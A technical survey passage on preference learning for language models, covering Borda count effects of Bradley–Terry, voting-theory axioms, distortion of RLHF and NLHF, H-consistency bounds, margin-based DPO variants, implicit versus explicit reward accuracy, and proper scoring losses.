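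Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the Borda count as replacing the value an annotator puts on a response with the response's percentile among all the alternatives, then averaging over annotators. For the 60%, B is halfway down the list, so it counts as 0.5 however much they value it. This makes extreme values count for less, which is harmful if a minority badly needs something. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students because most of its users have high incomes. Discounting extreme values can also be useful, since following whoever has the most intense preferences has risks too.

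Their work also gives an example in which the fitted order disagrees with both the majority preference and the average value. Response $a$ has value 10 for 60% of annotators and 0 for the rest, $b$ has value 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and $c$ has value 2 for everyone. Response $a$ has the highest average value, 6, against 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer $b$ to $c$, which gives $b$ the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for $a$, and so puts it first in the fitted order. The logistic loss can therefore give the wrong order even when the target is average value instead of majority preference.

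No other loss on anonymous comparisons could always recover the average either. Suppose $a$ is worth 0 to everyone, and $b$ is worth 3 to half of annotators and −1 to the other half. If $b$'s value falls by 2 for everyone, its average drops from 1 to −1 and $a$ becomes the better response, but annotators still split 50/50. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility to any continuous model of how annotators choose. Recording who made each comparison can avoid the problem, and they show that even two comparisons from the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO.

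Consistency theorems do not address these problems, because they take the task loss as given. Mohri and Zhong, for example, assume there is a ground truth to learn and treat the choice of aggregation rule as a separate problem.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the 60% claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would come first.

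### Two axioms from voting theory

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, avoid choosing a task loss by asking for properties that almost any aggregation method should have. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the model can represent an order that agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores reproduce that order.

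The logistic loss satisfies Pareto optimality when each response has its own free score, annotators have complete rankings, and all pairs are equally common. If everyone prefers $i$ to $j$, anyone who prefers $j$ to a third response also prefers $i$ to it, so $i$ has more wins. Majority consistency fails even under these conditions, as the example with A, B and C shows.

Real reward models compute scores from features, and this can break Pareto optimality too. Ge and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and assume that annotators' preferences have the same form. They prove that every non-decreasing convex loss with $\inf_x \ell(x) < \ell(0)$ violates both axioms on some data. The logistic and hinge losses meet these conditions.

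Their construction, slightly adapted, uses two features, $x$ and $y$. A larger group of annotators ranks responses by $x + y$ and a smaller group by $-x$, so the groups rank the responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. By symmetry, the logistic loss is lowest when the two reward gaps between neighbouring responses are equal, which requires a reward proportional to $x$ alone. The construction then adds a near-copy of each response, with the copy of (0, 0) at $(-\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)$. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, since $x + y$ and $-x$ each rise by $\varepsilon$, but its reward is lower because $x$ has fallen. For small $\varepsilon$, ranking this pair wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, and correcting it would worsen the fit for the responses that are far apart.

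More flexible models do not entirely remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. The proofs fix the model's size before choosing the responses, so a model large enough for its data can escape these examples. They also show that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards regain Pareto optimality if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction of feature space and always by the same distance. Majority consistency can fail even on such data.

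How much this matters depends on who the "annotators" are. A large crowd rarely agrees unanimously, so Pareto optimality seldom applies. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it is more relevant when a developer trains on a few written principles and treats each as a voter. A reward model could then prefer a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

Methods that do not minimise a loss over individual comparisons can satisfy both axioms. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. It gives each position to the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a linear program whose solutions satisfy both axioms and rank first any response that beats all others head-to-head. It handles majority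 cycles by deleting some majority preferences, but never a unanimous one.

### How much average benefit is lost

An axiom is either satisfied or violated, and a violation may be trivial. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the size of the loss instead. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes comparisons according to a personal Bradley–Terry model,

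$$P(\text{user prefers } x \text{ to } y) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(u(x) - u(y))\big),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how decisive the choices are. The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over user populations and with unlimited data.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

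$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}.$$

If users choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, then $\gamma \approx 4.6$ and the formula gives 2.34. This loss arises, for example, when 1% of users value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at about 0.0043. Because $\sigma$ flattens out for large differences in utility, the minority's strong preference raises $a$'s win rate only as much as the majority's weak preference lowers it. All win rates are therefore 50%, so no method can distinguish $a$ from the other responses, although its average utility is 2.34 times theirs.

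RLHF's distortion depends on how far the policy may move from the reference model. With no limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Its distortion is then more than 2.34 in this example and at most about 5.5, the square of 2.34. For large $\gamma$, it is at least about $\gamma$, twice the unavoidable amount. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

A limit on the KL divergence can make the loss grow exponentially with $\gamma$. Suppose that $\gamma \approx 4.6$, and that 96% of users value responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0.22, 0 and 1, while 4% value them at 0, 1 and 0. If 99% of sampled responses are $c$, the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend mostly on how often each beats $c$, which is 4.6% for $a$ and 4.9% for $b$. So $b$ gets the higher score. This wouldn't matter if the policy could choose $c$, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never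 produces $c$, the KL limit only allows the policy to choose between $a$ and $b$. The policy then picks $b$, even though its average utility is 0.04 and that of $a$ is 0.21.

If the developer does not draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound, even for a fixed $\gamma$. Gölz and colleagues point out that the chatbot leaderboard Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of model and deliberately compares new and highly ranked systems more often than others.

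These are worst cases, and the exponential one relies on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the reference model produces. Developers often avoid the mismatch by drawing these responses from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can still exceed the unavoidable amount in that case, but they leave open how large it is.

### The case for Bradley–Terry

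The strongest argument for Bradley–Terry is that it often ranks responses correctly even when its assumption about choice probabilities is wrong. Suppose the true choice probabilities are $p_{ij} = F(r^*_i - r^*_j)$ for some increasing function $F$ that is not the logistic curve. A response with a higher true reward then wins more often against every opponent, so it has a higher Borda count. If the developer draws the two responses in a pair independently, it also has a higher fitted score, although the gaps between the scores may be wrong.

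Disagreement between annotators need not cause errors either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for unusual distributions, the fitted order matches average utility if each annotator's value for a response is the response's average plus independent noise with the same distribution for every response. A, B and C violate this condition because annotators rank A either first or last but never rank B below second. Bradley–Terry is therefore a reasonable approximation when disagreement resembles noise, but not when some responses are much more divisive than others.

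Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the labels in Anthropic's public preference data, in which annotators judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested reward models on pairs of one safe and one harmful response to a jailbreak prompt. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both, without marking which objective each label reflected, preferred the harmful response 25% of the time, which is a substantial weakness.

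However, this required changing the data. In the original dataset, the harmlessness labels came mostly with prompts designed to elicit harm, so the reward model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To remove this clue, the researchers had a language model relabel half the data by the opposite standard. The text may contain context that is missing from the label, and a reward model that can use it has less hidden context to average over.

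When the context really is missing, one option is to keep a single response scale but predict a distribution over rewards instead of one number, and another is to drop the scale.

### Comparing policies instead of scoring responses

Fitting one number per pair copes with cycles but gives a policy no reward to maximise. *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed, instead trains the policy to win comparisons against other policies. In the notation of Gölz and colleagues, the learned policy is

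$$\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi_1}\,\min_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_1 \sim \pi_1,\; x_2 \sim \pi_2}\big[P(x_1 \succ x_2) - P(x_2 \succ x_1)\big],$$

where both policies must stay within the same KL distance of the reference model. This is a Nash equilibrium of a symmetric game, so the learned policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy allowed. Without the KL limit, NLHF coincides with *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984.

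In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium is to choose A every time, because 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. In the three-item cycle from the section on rankings, no item beats both others, and the equilibrium picks items 1 and 3 with probability 40% each and item 2 with probability 20%. For a short list, one can find the equilibrium by solving a linear program, whereas finding the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences is NP-hard.

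The approach also tolerates errors in the pair model. If every estimated win rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the equilibrium policy for the estimates has a true win rate of at least $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ against any allowed policy. This bound is linear in $\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the number of responses, but the estimates must be accurate for every pair, including pairs that are rare in the data.

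Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest possible distortion, 2.34 when $\gamma \approx 4.6$, for any sampling of pairs and any KL limit. The proof compares the equilibrium policy with the one that has the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of these comparisons, which limits how far its average utility can fall below the other's. In the example where RLHF chose $b$ over $a$, 70% of users prefer $a$ to $b$, so NLHF chooses $a$.

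That guarantee is for the worst case, and NLHF does worse than the reward model on some populations. If the 60% who rank A first value B at 0.5, then B has an average benefit of 0.7 and A only 0.6, so the reward model's choice is better. NLHF also gives all the probability to a response that beats every alternative by 51 to 49, however much the 49% dislike it. It is harder to train too, because the policy has to improve against opponents that are also improving, typically through self-play, rather than maximize a fixed reward.

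## Guarantees for the models that can actually be trained

Most of the results so far assume that a model can give any response any score. A neural network with a fixed size and bounded weights has less freedom, and classical consistency does not cover such restricted classes. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses consistent only within the trained class did significantly better than a loss consistent over all functions.

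### Bounds within a model class

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models that a developer can train (not the calibration function $H$), and let $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ be the lowest risk that any single model in the class attains. An *H-consistency bound* is an inequality

$$R_L(h) - R_L^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_L(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\Phi(h) - R_\Phi^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_\Phi(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

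that holds for every model $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and every data distribution, with $\Gamma$ a non-decreasing function.

The extra terms are *minimizability gaps*:

$$M_\Phi(\mathcal{H}) = R_\Phi^*(\mathcal{H}) - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} C_\Phi(h, x)\Big],$$

where $C_\Phi(h,x)$ is the conditional surrogate risk at input $x$. The expectation on the right lets a different member of the class handle each input, so the gap is the price of having to use one model everywhere. It enters the bound because the proofs work one input at a time. They compare a model's conditional risk with the lowest in the class at that input, and the average of these differences is the excess risk plus the gap.

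In the previous section's example, 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. An input is a pair of responses, and each model in the class gives every response one score. With separate scores for each pair, the average logistic loss could get down to 0.449. The best single set of scores has a loss of 0.560, so the gap is 0.111. These scores have no excess risk within the class, but they put B above A and contradict 6.7 percentage points more comparisons than the best order does. For the logistic loss and this class, $\Gamma(t) = \sqrt{2t}$ is valid. The resulting bound holds, but the gap makes it loose, at 0.47 compared with an actual excess of 0.067.

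*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that the gap is zero for the class of all measurable functions, which recovers the classical bounds. For other classes it is at most the approximation error, which is how much higher the best achievable loss is in the class than over all measurable functions. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) points out that the gap can be strictly smaller. Suppose raters are unanimous on every pair and no model in the class can separate two scores by more than 1. If one model scores the preferred item 1 higher on every pair, its logistic loss is 0.313, and no other model in the class does better on any pair. The gap is then zero, while the approximation error is 0.313.

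The surrogate gap also vanishes if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the true reward. If the class does not contain it, the mix of pairs affects the result even when annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates this with a policy that has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives three responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reported results correspond to true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. When all pairs are equally common, DPO gives the best response, the second, a probability of 48%. With about ten times as many comparisons between the first and third responses, the second becomes the least likely, at 21%, and the average reward falls from 1.00 under the uniform starting policy to 0.895. DPO still ranks as well as the class allows, since no other value of $\theta$ misorders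 fewer of the sampled comparisons. The class cannot order all three pairs correctly, so the most common pair determines the result.

### A pair that no model can separate

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, ICML 2026) applies this framework to preference learning. Its main negative theorem is that H-consistency bounds are uninformative for any model class that contains the zero function and has two further properties.

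The class must be *regular*, meaning that for any two responses, some model ranks the first higher and some model ranks the second higher. It must also be *equicontinuous*, which Mohri and Zhong use to mean only that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there are a prompt and two different responses whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every model in the class. For example, if the models are linear with weight vectors of length at most $W$, any two different responses whose feature vectors are less than $\varepsilon/W$ apart form such a pair. The usual definition of equicontinuity instead requires that, around every point, all functions in the class give nearby inputs nearby values.

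For the proof, let $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and suppose the data consist of a single pair of responses whose scores no model in the class can separate by more than $\varepsilon$. Every rater prefers the second response. A model that scores every response zero ties the pair, which the task loss counts as an error by definition, so its ranking error is 1. Regularity ensures that another model in the class has an error of 0. The zero model has a logistic loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and the best loss in the class is at least $\ln(1+e^{-0.01}) \approx 0.688$ because no model can separate the scores by more than 0.01. The zero model's surrogate excess is therefore at most 0.005, although its task excess is 1.

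There is only one input, so both minimizability gaps are zero and any valid $\Gamma$ must satisfy $\Gamma(0.005) \ge 1$. Repeating the argument with smaller $\varepsilon$ gives $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for every $t > 0$, and continuity gives $\Gamma(0) \ge 1$. **The bound then guarantees only that the excess ranking error is at most 1, which is true of any model.** The argument works for every continuous, non-increasing surrogate, so switching from the logistic to the hinge loss does not help. It also does not depend on the tie, because a model that gets the order wrong by 0.01 has a surrogate excess of at most 0.01.

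In *Ranking with Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved an earlier version for linear models and one-hidden-layer networks with bounded weights. They remedied this by changing the task so that the model abstains, with a penalty $c$, on any pair whose inputs are closer than a threshold $\gamma$. For linear models and the hinge loss, the task excess is then at most the surrogate excess divided by $\min(W\gamma, 1)$, apart from the minimizability gaps.

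They also tested abstention on the image dataset CIFAR-10, with an exponential surrogate. Without abstention, the model misordered 8.33% of pairs. Abstaining on pairs closer than 0.7, with a penalty of 0.1 for each, reduced the total loss only to 8.25%. The rate at which the loss rises with the penalty implies that about 7% of pairs were below the threshold, and that the model had misordered about 11% of them, against 8% of the rest. Close pairs were therefore somewhat harder to order, but far from the worst case in the theorem.

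### Requiring a margin

Mohri and Zhong instead require a *margin*, a minimum difference between scores. In the strict version, every model in the class must separate the scores of every pair of responses by at least $\gamma$, and the class must include models that reach differences of exactly $+\gamma$ and $-\gamma$.

Suppose a share $\eta > 1/2$ of raters prefer the first response. A model that misorders the pair now has a score difference of $-\gamma$ or lower, so its conditional surrogate risk is at least $\eta\,\Phi(-\gamma) + (1-\eta)\,\Phi(\gamma)$. A model with a difference of $+\gamma$ has a risk of $\eta\,\Phi(\gamma) + (1-\eta)\,\Phi(-\gamma)$. The surrogate excess is therefore at least

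$$(2\eta - 1)\,\big[\Phi(-\gamma) - \Phi(\gamma)\big],$$

and $2\eta - 1$ is the task excess. For the DPO loss $\Phi(u) = \ln(1 + e^{-\beta u})$, the bracket equals $\beta\gamma$. **Apart from the minimizability gaps, the excess ranking error is then at most $1/(\beta\gamma)$ times the surrogate excess.** With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, a surrogate excess of 0.005 guarantees a task excess of at most 0.05.

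Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that almost no neural network meets this condition. If the prompts form a connected set and a continuous model prefers one response for some prompts and the other response for others, then its score difference is zero for some prompt. The theorem applies to models whose preferences never depend on the prompt, and to discontinuous models such as decision trees.

They make an exception for finite data when raters are unanimous on each pair, some model orders every pair correctly, and that model's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities) can be multiplied by any positive number. The margin can then grow without limit, so $1/(\beta\gamma)$ shrinks to zero, and driving the DPO loss to zero removes every ranking error. This result covers only the pairs in the data, and a single pair on which raters split 70/30 violates its assumptions.

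For practical use, they move the margin from the model class into the loss, which becomes $\Phi(u - \gamma)$, where $u$ is the score difference in favour of the preferred response. A correctly ordered pair now still incurs a substantial loss until its difference exceeds $\gamma$. The guarantee changes to

$$R_L(h) - R_L^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_L(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \frac{R_{\Phi_\gamma}(h) - R_{\Phi_\gamma}^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_{\Phi_\gamma}(\mathcal{H})}{\Phi(-\gamma)} + A_\gamma(\mathcal{H}),$$

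where $\Phi_\gamma$ is the shifted loss. The additive term $A_\gamma$ is the average over inputs of the lowest conditional shifted risk, divided by $\Phi(-\gamma)$, minus the average of the lowest conditional ranking error.

The shift does nothing for the exponential loss, because $e^{-(u-\gamma)} = e^{\gamma}e^{-u}$ and the constant cancels. For other losses, Mohri and Zhong argue that a uniform margin is too blunt, since it forces a model to invent differences between near-synonyms. Their *structure-aware DPO* (SA-DPO) scales the margin by a distance $d(y, y')$ between the responses:

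$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SA}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \tau\, d(y_w, y_l)\right)\right].$$

The distance can come from text embeddings, the number of edits that turn one response into the other, or the difference between the two responses' scores under a trusted reward model.

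Mohri and Zhong also rank losses by how strong their guarantees remain when the model cannot reach the margin $\gamma$. If score differences never exceed $K < \gamma$, even a perfect ranking leaves a term $\Phi(K-\gamma)/\Phi(-\gamma)$ in the bound. With $K = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$, this term is 0.80 for the hinge loss, 0.76 for the logistic loss with $\beta = 1$, and 0.51 for a cubed hinge loss. They conclude that when a model's scores are bounded, losses that grow faster for misordered pairs give better guarantees.

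### Experiments with margins

The main experiments compare SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO, a variant that has a fixed margin and no reference model. Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a smaller dataset, DPO-Mix-7k. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. SimPO's margin was 0.7, and they set $\tau$ so that SA-DPO's average margin was the same. They split the test pairs at the median embedding distance into "distinct" and "ambiguous" halves. The accuracies are means over five runs:

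| Share of test pairs (%) | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: distinct pairs in the right order | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback: ambiguous pairs in the right order | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback: hardest ambiguous pairs in the right order | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| DPO-Mix-7k: distinct pairs in the right order | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| DPO-Mix-7k: ambiguous pairs in the right order | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
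| Qwen2.5: pairs that exceed the target margin | 58.0 | 63.0 | 72.3 |

SA-DPO scores highest in every row. It leads DPO by about two points on both the distinct and ambiguous halves of each dataset. Its 11-point gain on the hardest pairs, the 20% most ambiguous, doesn't fit well with these results. It implies that DPO is more accurate than SA-DPO on the remaining ambiguous pairs, by 74.8% to 74.3% if the hardest pairs are a fifth of the ambiguous half, or by 80.0% to 75.7% if they are a fifth of all test pairs. SimPO also beat DPO by six points on the hardest pairs, though its uniform margin should have hurt it on near-identical responses.

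The margin-satisfaction figures are hard to interpret because Mohri and Zhong do not say whether the target was the same for all three models. SA-DPO's own targets are lower for similar pairs, which would make them easier to meet.

Two smaller experiments test the theory more directly. In one, the researchers trained on 100 pairs of near-synonyms. DPO stopped at a loss of 0.1695, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. The researchers attribute SA-DPO's lower loss to its relaxed margin, but ordinary DPO has no margin to relax, and subtracting a margin can only raise the loss for given scores. SA-DPO also separated the synonyms by about 6.32, compared with 1.70 for DPO, so it distinguished them more sharply. Some other difference in the training must explain the result.

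The other experiment compared three losses on Anthropic's public preference data, with a margin of 1 and a deliberately small set of trainable weights. After 550 steps, accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss of DPO, 94.5% with the squared loss of a method called IPO, and 99.7% with the cubed hinge loss. This order matches the theory, but Mohri and Zhong do not state whether they measured accuracy on training or test pairs. Human preference labels are noisy, and the best test accuracy in their main experiments was below 80%, so the 99.7% is most likely training accuracy. In that case, the results would support the claim that faster-growing losses enforce a margin more strongly, but not that they rank new responses better.

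Finally, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models generated responses to 200 held-out prompts. An automatic judge, PairRM, preferred SA-DPO's response to DPO's 58.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%, so SA-DPO probably has an advantage according to PairRM, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

### How far the negative result reaches

The theorem concerns excess risk within the class, which can be small when the loss is large. In the one-pair example, the zero model's loss is 0.693. Its excess is tiny only because every other model in the class does almost as badly. The logistic loss is at least $\ln 2$ on every pair that a model misorders or ties, whatever the value of $\beta$, so

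$$R_L(h) \le \frac{R_\Phi(h)}{\ln 2}$$

for any model class and any distribution. If the average DPO loss is 0.07, the model misorders at most about 10% of comparisons. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that ranking error can stay arbitrarily high as the surrogate loss goes to zero. In a summary for lay readers, Mohri and Zhong write that a model can "appear to perform perfectly on the surrogate" while ranking responses incorrectly. Neither statement is true of the loss itself.

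This inequality is of little use when raters disagree. At a 70/30 split, the lowest possible loss is 0.611, so the inequality guarantees only that the error rate is at most 88%. A developer with noisy data therefore needs a bound on excess risk, but the theorem shows that no such bound holds for every distribution.

But such a bound must hold for every distribution, and the proof uses one that puts all the data on a single nearly indistinguishable pair. If pairs like this make up 1% of the comparisons, they can add at most one percentage point to the ranking error. Misordering two near-synonyms is often harmless, but misordering two responses that differ by one character can be harmful, as with "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg". SA-DPO with an edit distance would require only a small margin between those two.

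It is also unclear whether language models satisfy the assumptions. Mohri and Zhong argue that they are equicontinuous because they compute continuous functions. But equicontinuity requires one limit on score differences to hold for the whole class, which the continuity of each model does not guarantee. If scores can be multiplied by any positive number, a model that separates a pair at all can be scaled to separate it by any amount, so the class is not equicontinuous. Yet Mohri and Zhong assume such scaling when they explain why margins work well for large language models. Regularity and equicontinuity also contradict each other if there are finitely many possible texts, as there are when length is limited. Every model would then have to give some pair equal scores, but regularity requires the class to contain models that order the pair each way. With bounded weights and a very large set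 of texts, some pairs could still be extremely hard to separate, so the theorem remains a fair warning about such classes.

The claim that a margin is *necessary* for consistency is harder to defend. The shifted loss is itself a continuous, non-increasing surrogate, so the negative theorem applies to it too. On the one-pair example with $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the additive term $A_\gamma$ is about 0.994, and the new bound is as empty as the old one. In fact, when one writes out the terms, the shifted bound reduces to

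$$R_L(h) \le \frac{R_{\Phi_\gamma}(h)}{\Phi(-\gamma)},$$

and setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the inequality for ordinary DPO above. The margin changes the numbers in the guarantee but does not create it.

Label noise makes the additive term large even for a model class without restrictions. At a 60/40 preference with $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the shifted conditional risk is lowest at a score difference of about 0.73, where it equals 1.260. Dividing by $\Phi(-1) = \ln(1+e) \approx 1.313$ and subtracting the unavoidable error of 0.4 gives

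$$A_\gamma \approx 0.959 - 0.4 = 0.559.$$

Even at the exact minimum, the bound on the excess ranking error is 0.56, although misordering this pair adds only $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ to the error. The margin hardly helps, since the term would be 0.571 without it.

No choice of margin or convex loss fixes this. Let $q$ be the share of raters in the minority. By convexity, the shifted conditional risk is at least

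$$q\,\big[\Phi(s-\gamma) + \Phi(-s-\gamma)\big] \ge 2q\,\Phi(-\gamma)$$

at every score difference $s$, so $A_\gamma$ is at least $2q - q = q$. The largest possible excess error on the pair is $1 - 2q$. Whenever the minority is larger than one third, the bound is therefore weaker than the trivial one. Noise also changes the ranking of the losses. For the 60/40 pair with $\gamma = 1$, the additive term is 0.40 for the hinge loss and 0.57 for the cubed hinge, which had looked best without noise.

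The classical theory handles this pair. The ordinary logistic loss is minimised at a score difference of 0.41, with the majority's choice on top, and its bound has no additive term. The shifted loss also passes the slope test of Bartlett and colleagues, so it orders the pair correctly too, but its minimiser no longer equals the log-odds. Margins may still be useful in training, as the experiments suggest, but the reason would have to be optimisation or generalisation to new pairs rather than consistency.

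### Measured ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often trained language models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This ranking accuracy was below 60% on most common preference datasets for widely used models of the time, including versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Zephyr. On one dataset with several raters per comparison, the models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for response length. Without that adjustment, perfectly optimising the training objective would have given a median accuracy of 93% to 99%, depending on the model.

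These figures use a different decoder from the one that matches DPO's loss, so they don't directly show that the surrogate fails. DPO's loss depends on the implicit reward, the log-ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, whereas Chen and colleagues compare the policy's probabilities alone. They argue that their comparison matters more in practice, because users receive samples from the policy. A response's probability also falls with its length, and preferred responses tend to be longer, which helps explain accuracies below 50%.

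Their theorem gives the exact relation between the two. Let $c$ be the log of how many times likelier the rejected response is than the preferred one under the reference model. The policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most $\ln(1 + e^{-\beta c})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.693 for $c = 0$, 0.313 for $c = 10$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$. $c$ can easily be large for long responses, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. With the same $\beta$ and a 70/30 preference, even the exact minimiser leaves the rejected response likelier if it was more than about 4,800 times likelier under the reference model.

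Training thus tends to widen the gap on pairs that the reference model already orders correctly. A 2.8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. The implicit reward can improve on all of these pairs without changing the order of the probabilities.

Later studies measure the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is what consistency theorems concern. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that it fitted the training data about as well as an explicit reward model. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, its accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

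Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same data and the same logistic loss. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole response. The accuracies after training on UltraFeedback were:

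| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same comparisons, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues attribute the explicit model's advantage in the top two rows to the way each model learns from individual words. In an implicit model, raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others in the same position, including synonyms, so training on a preferred response can reduce the implicit reward of a paraphrase. In a controlled test, preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement and rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model ordered the original responses perfectly, on both training prompts and new ones. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ordered them perfectly, but the implicit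 models ordered only about 2% of pairs correctly, far below chance.

They also tested the rival explanation that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained one to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once and return to the start. It reached 99.3% accuracy on new graphs but never generated a correct cycle.

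Surrogate consistency cannot explain these differences, because both models minimise the same surrogate. Many parameter settings of a large network fit the training comparisons equally well, and the way the network computes its reward influences which of them gradient descent finds. An H-consistency bound does not explain the differences either, since it takes the surrogate risk on the distribution of interest as given. For the paraphrases, that risk was high even though the training loss was close to zero.

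A more recent benchmark shows the same gap between explicit and implicit rewards. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that each call for one of four response styles, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. The best model ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly. An explicit reward model from the open Tulu 3 family scored 62.7%, and the DPO-trained model from the same family scored 55.4%, not far above chance. No model picked the right response out of four more than 49.3% of the time. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and the preferences concern only style, so these accuracies may not carry over to the judgements of real users.

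## Probability distributions as outputs

When raters split 70/30 over two responses, a model that outputs a probability distribution can represent the split, but a ranking can't. The standard for a good distribution depends on its use. A forecast is good if it leads to good decisions. A developer sampling from a language model may want the samples to resemble human text or may want each one to be correct. A reward model can also output a distribution over the values that different annotators place on a response, although its training data contain only comparisons.

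### Losses that recover the true distribution

Let $q$ be the true distribution of the label at some input and $p$ the model's prediction. A loss $\ell(p, y)$ scores the prediction against the label $y$. The loss is *proper* if predicting $p = q$ minimises the expected loss $\sum_y q_y\,\ell(p,y)$ for every $q$, and *strictly proper* if no other prediction does as well.

The log loss, $\ell(p,y) = -\ln p_y$, is strictly proper. Its excess risk at an input is

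$$\sum_y q_y \ln\frac{1}{p_y} - \sum_y q_y \ln\frac{1}{q_y} = \sum_y q_y \ln\frac{q_y}{p_y} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

which is positive unless $p = q$, because $\ln t \le t - 1$ with equality only at $t = 1$. **A model that minimises the log loss over all functions therefore recovers the true distribution.** Language models learn to predict the next token with this loss, usually under the name cross-entropy.

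The loss $1 - p_y$ lacks this property, although it also falls as the model puts more probability on the observed outcome. For the film whose viewers give one, two or three stars with probabilities 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35, the expected loss is $1 - 0.45p_1 - 0.20p_2 - 0.35p_3$. This is smallest at $p_1 = 1$, so a model trained on this loss learns to assign probability 1 to one star.

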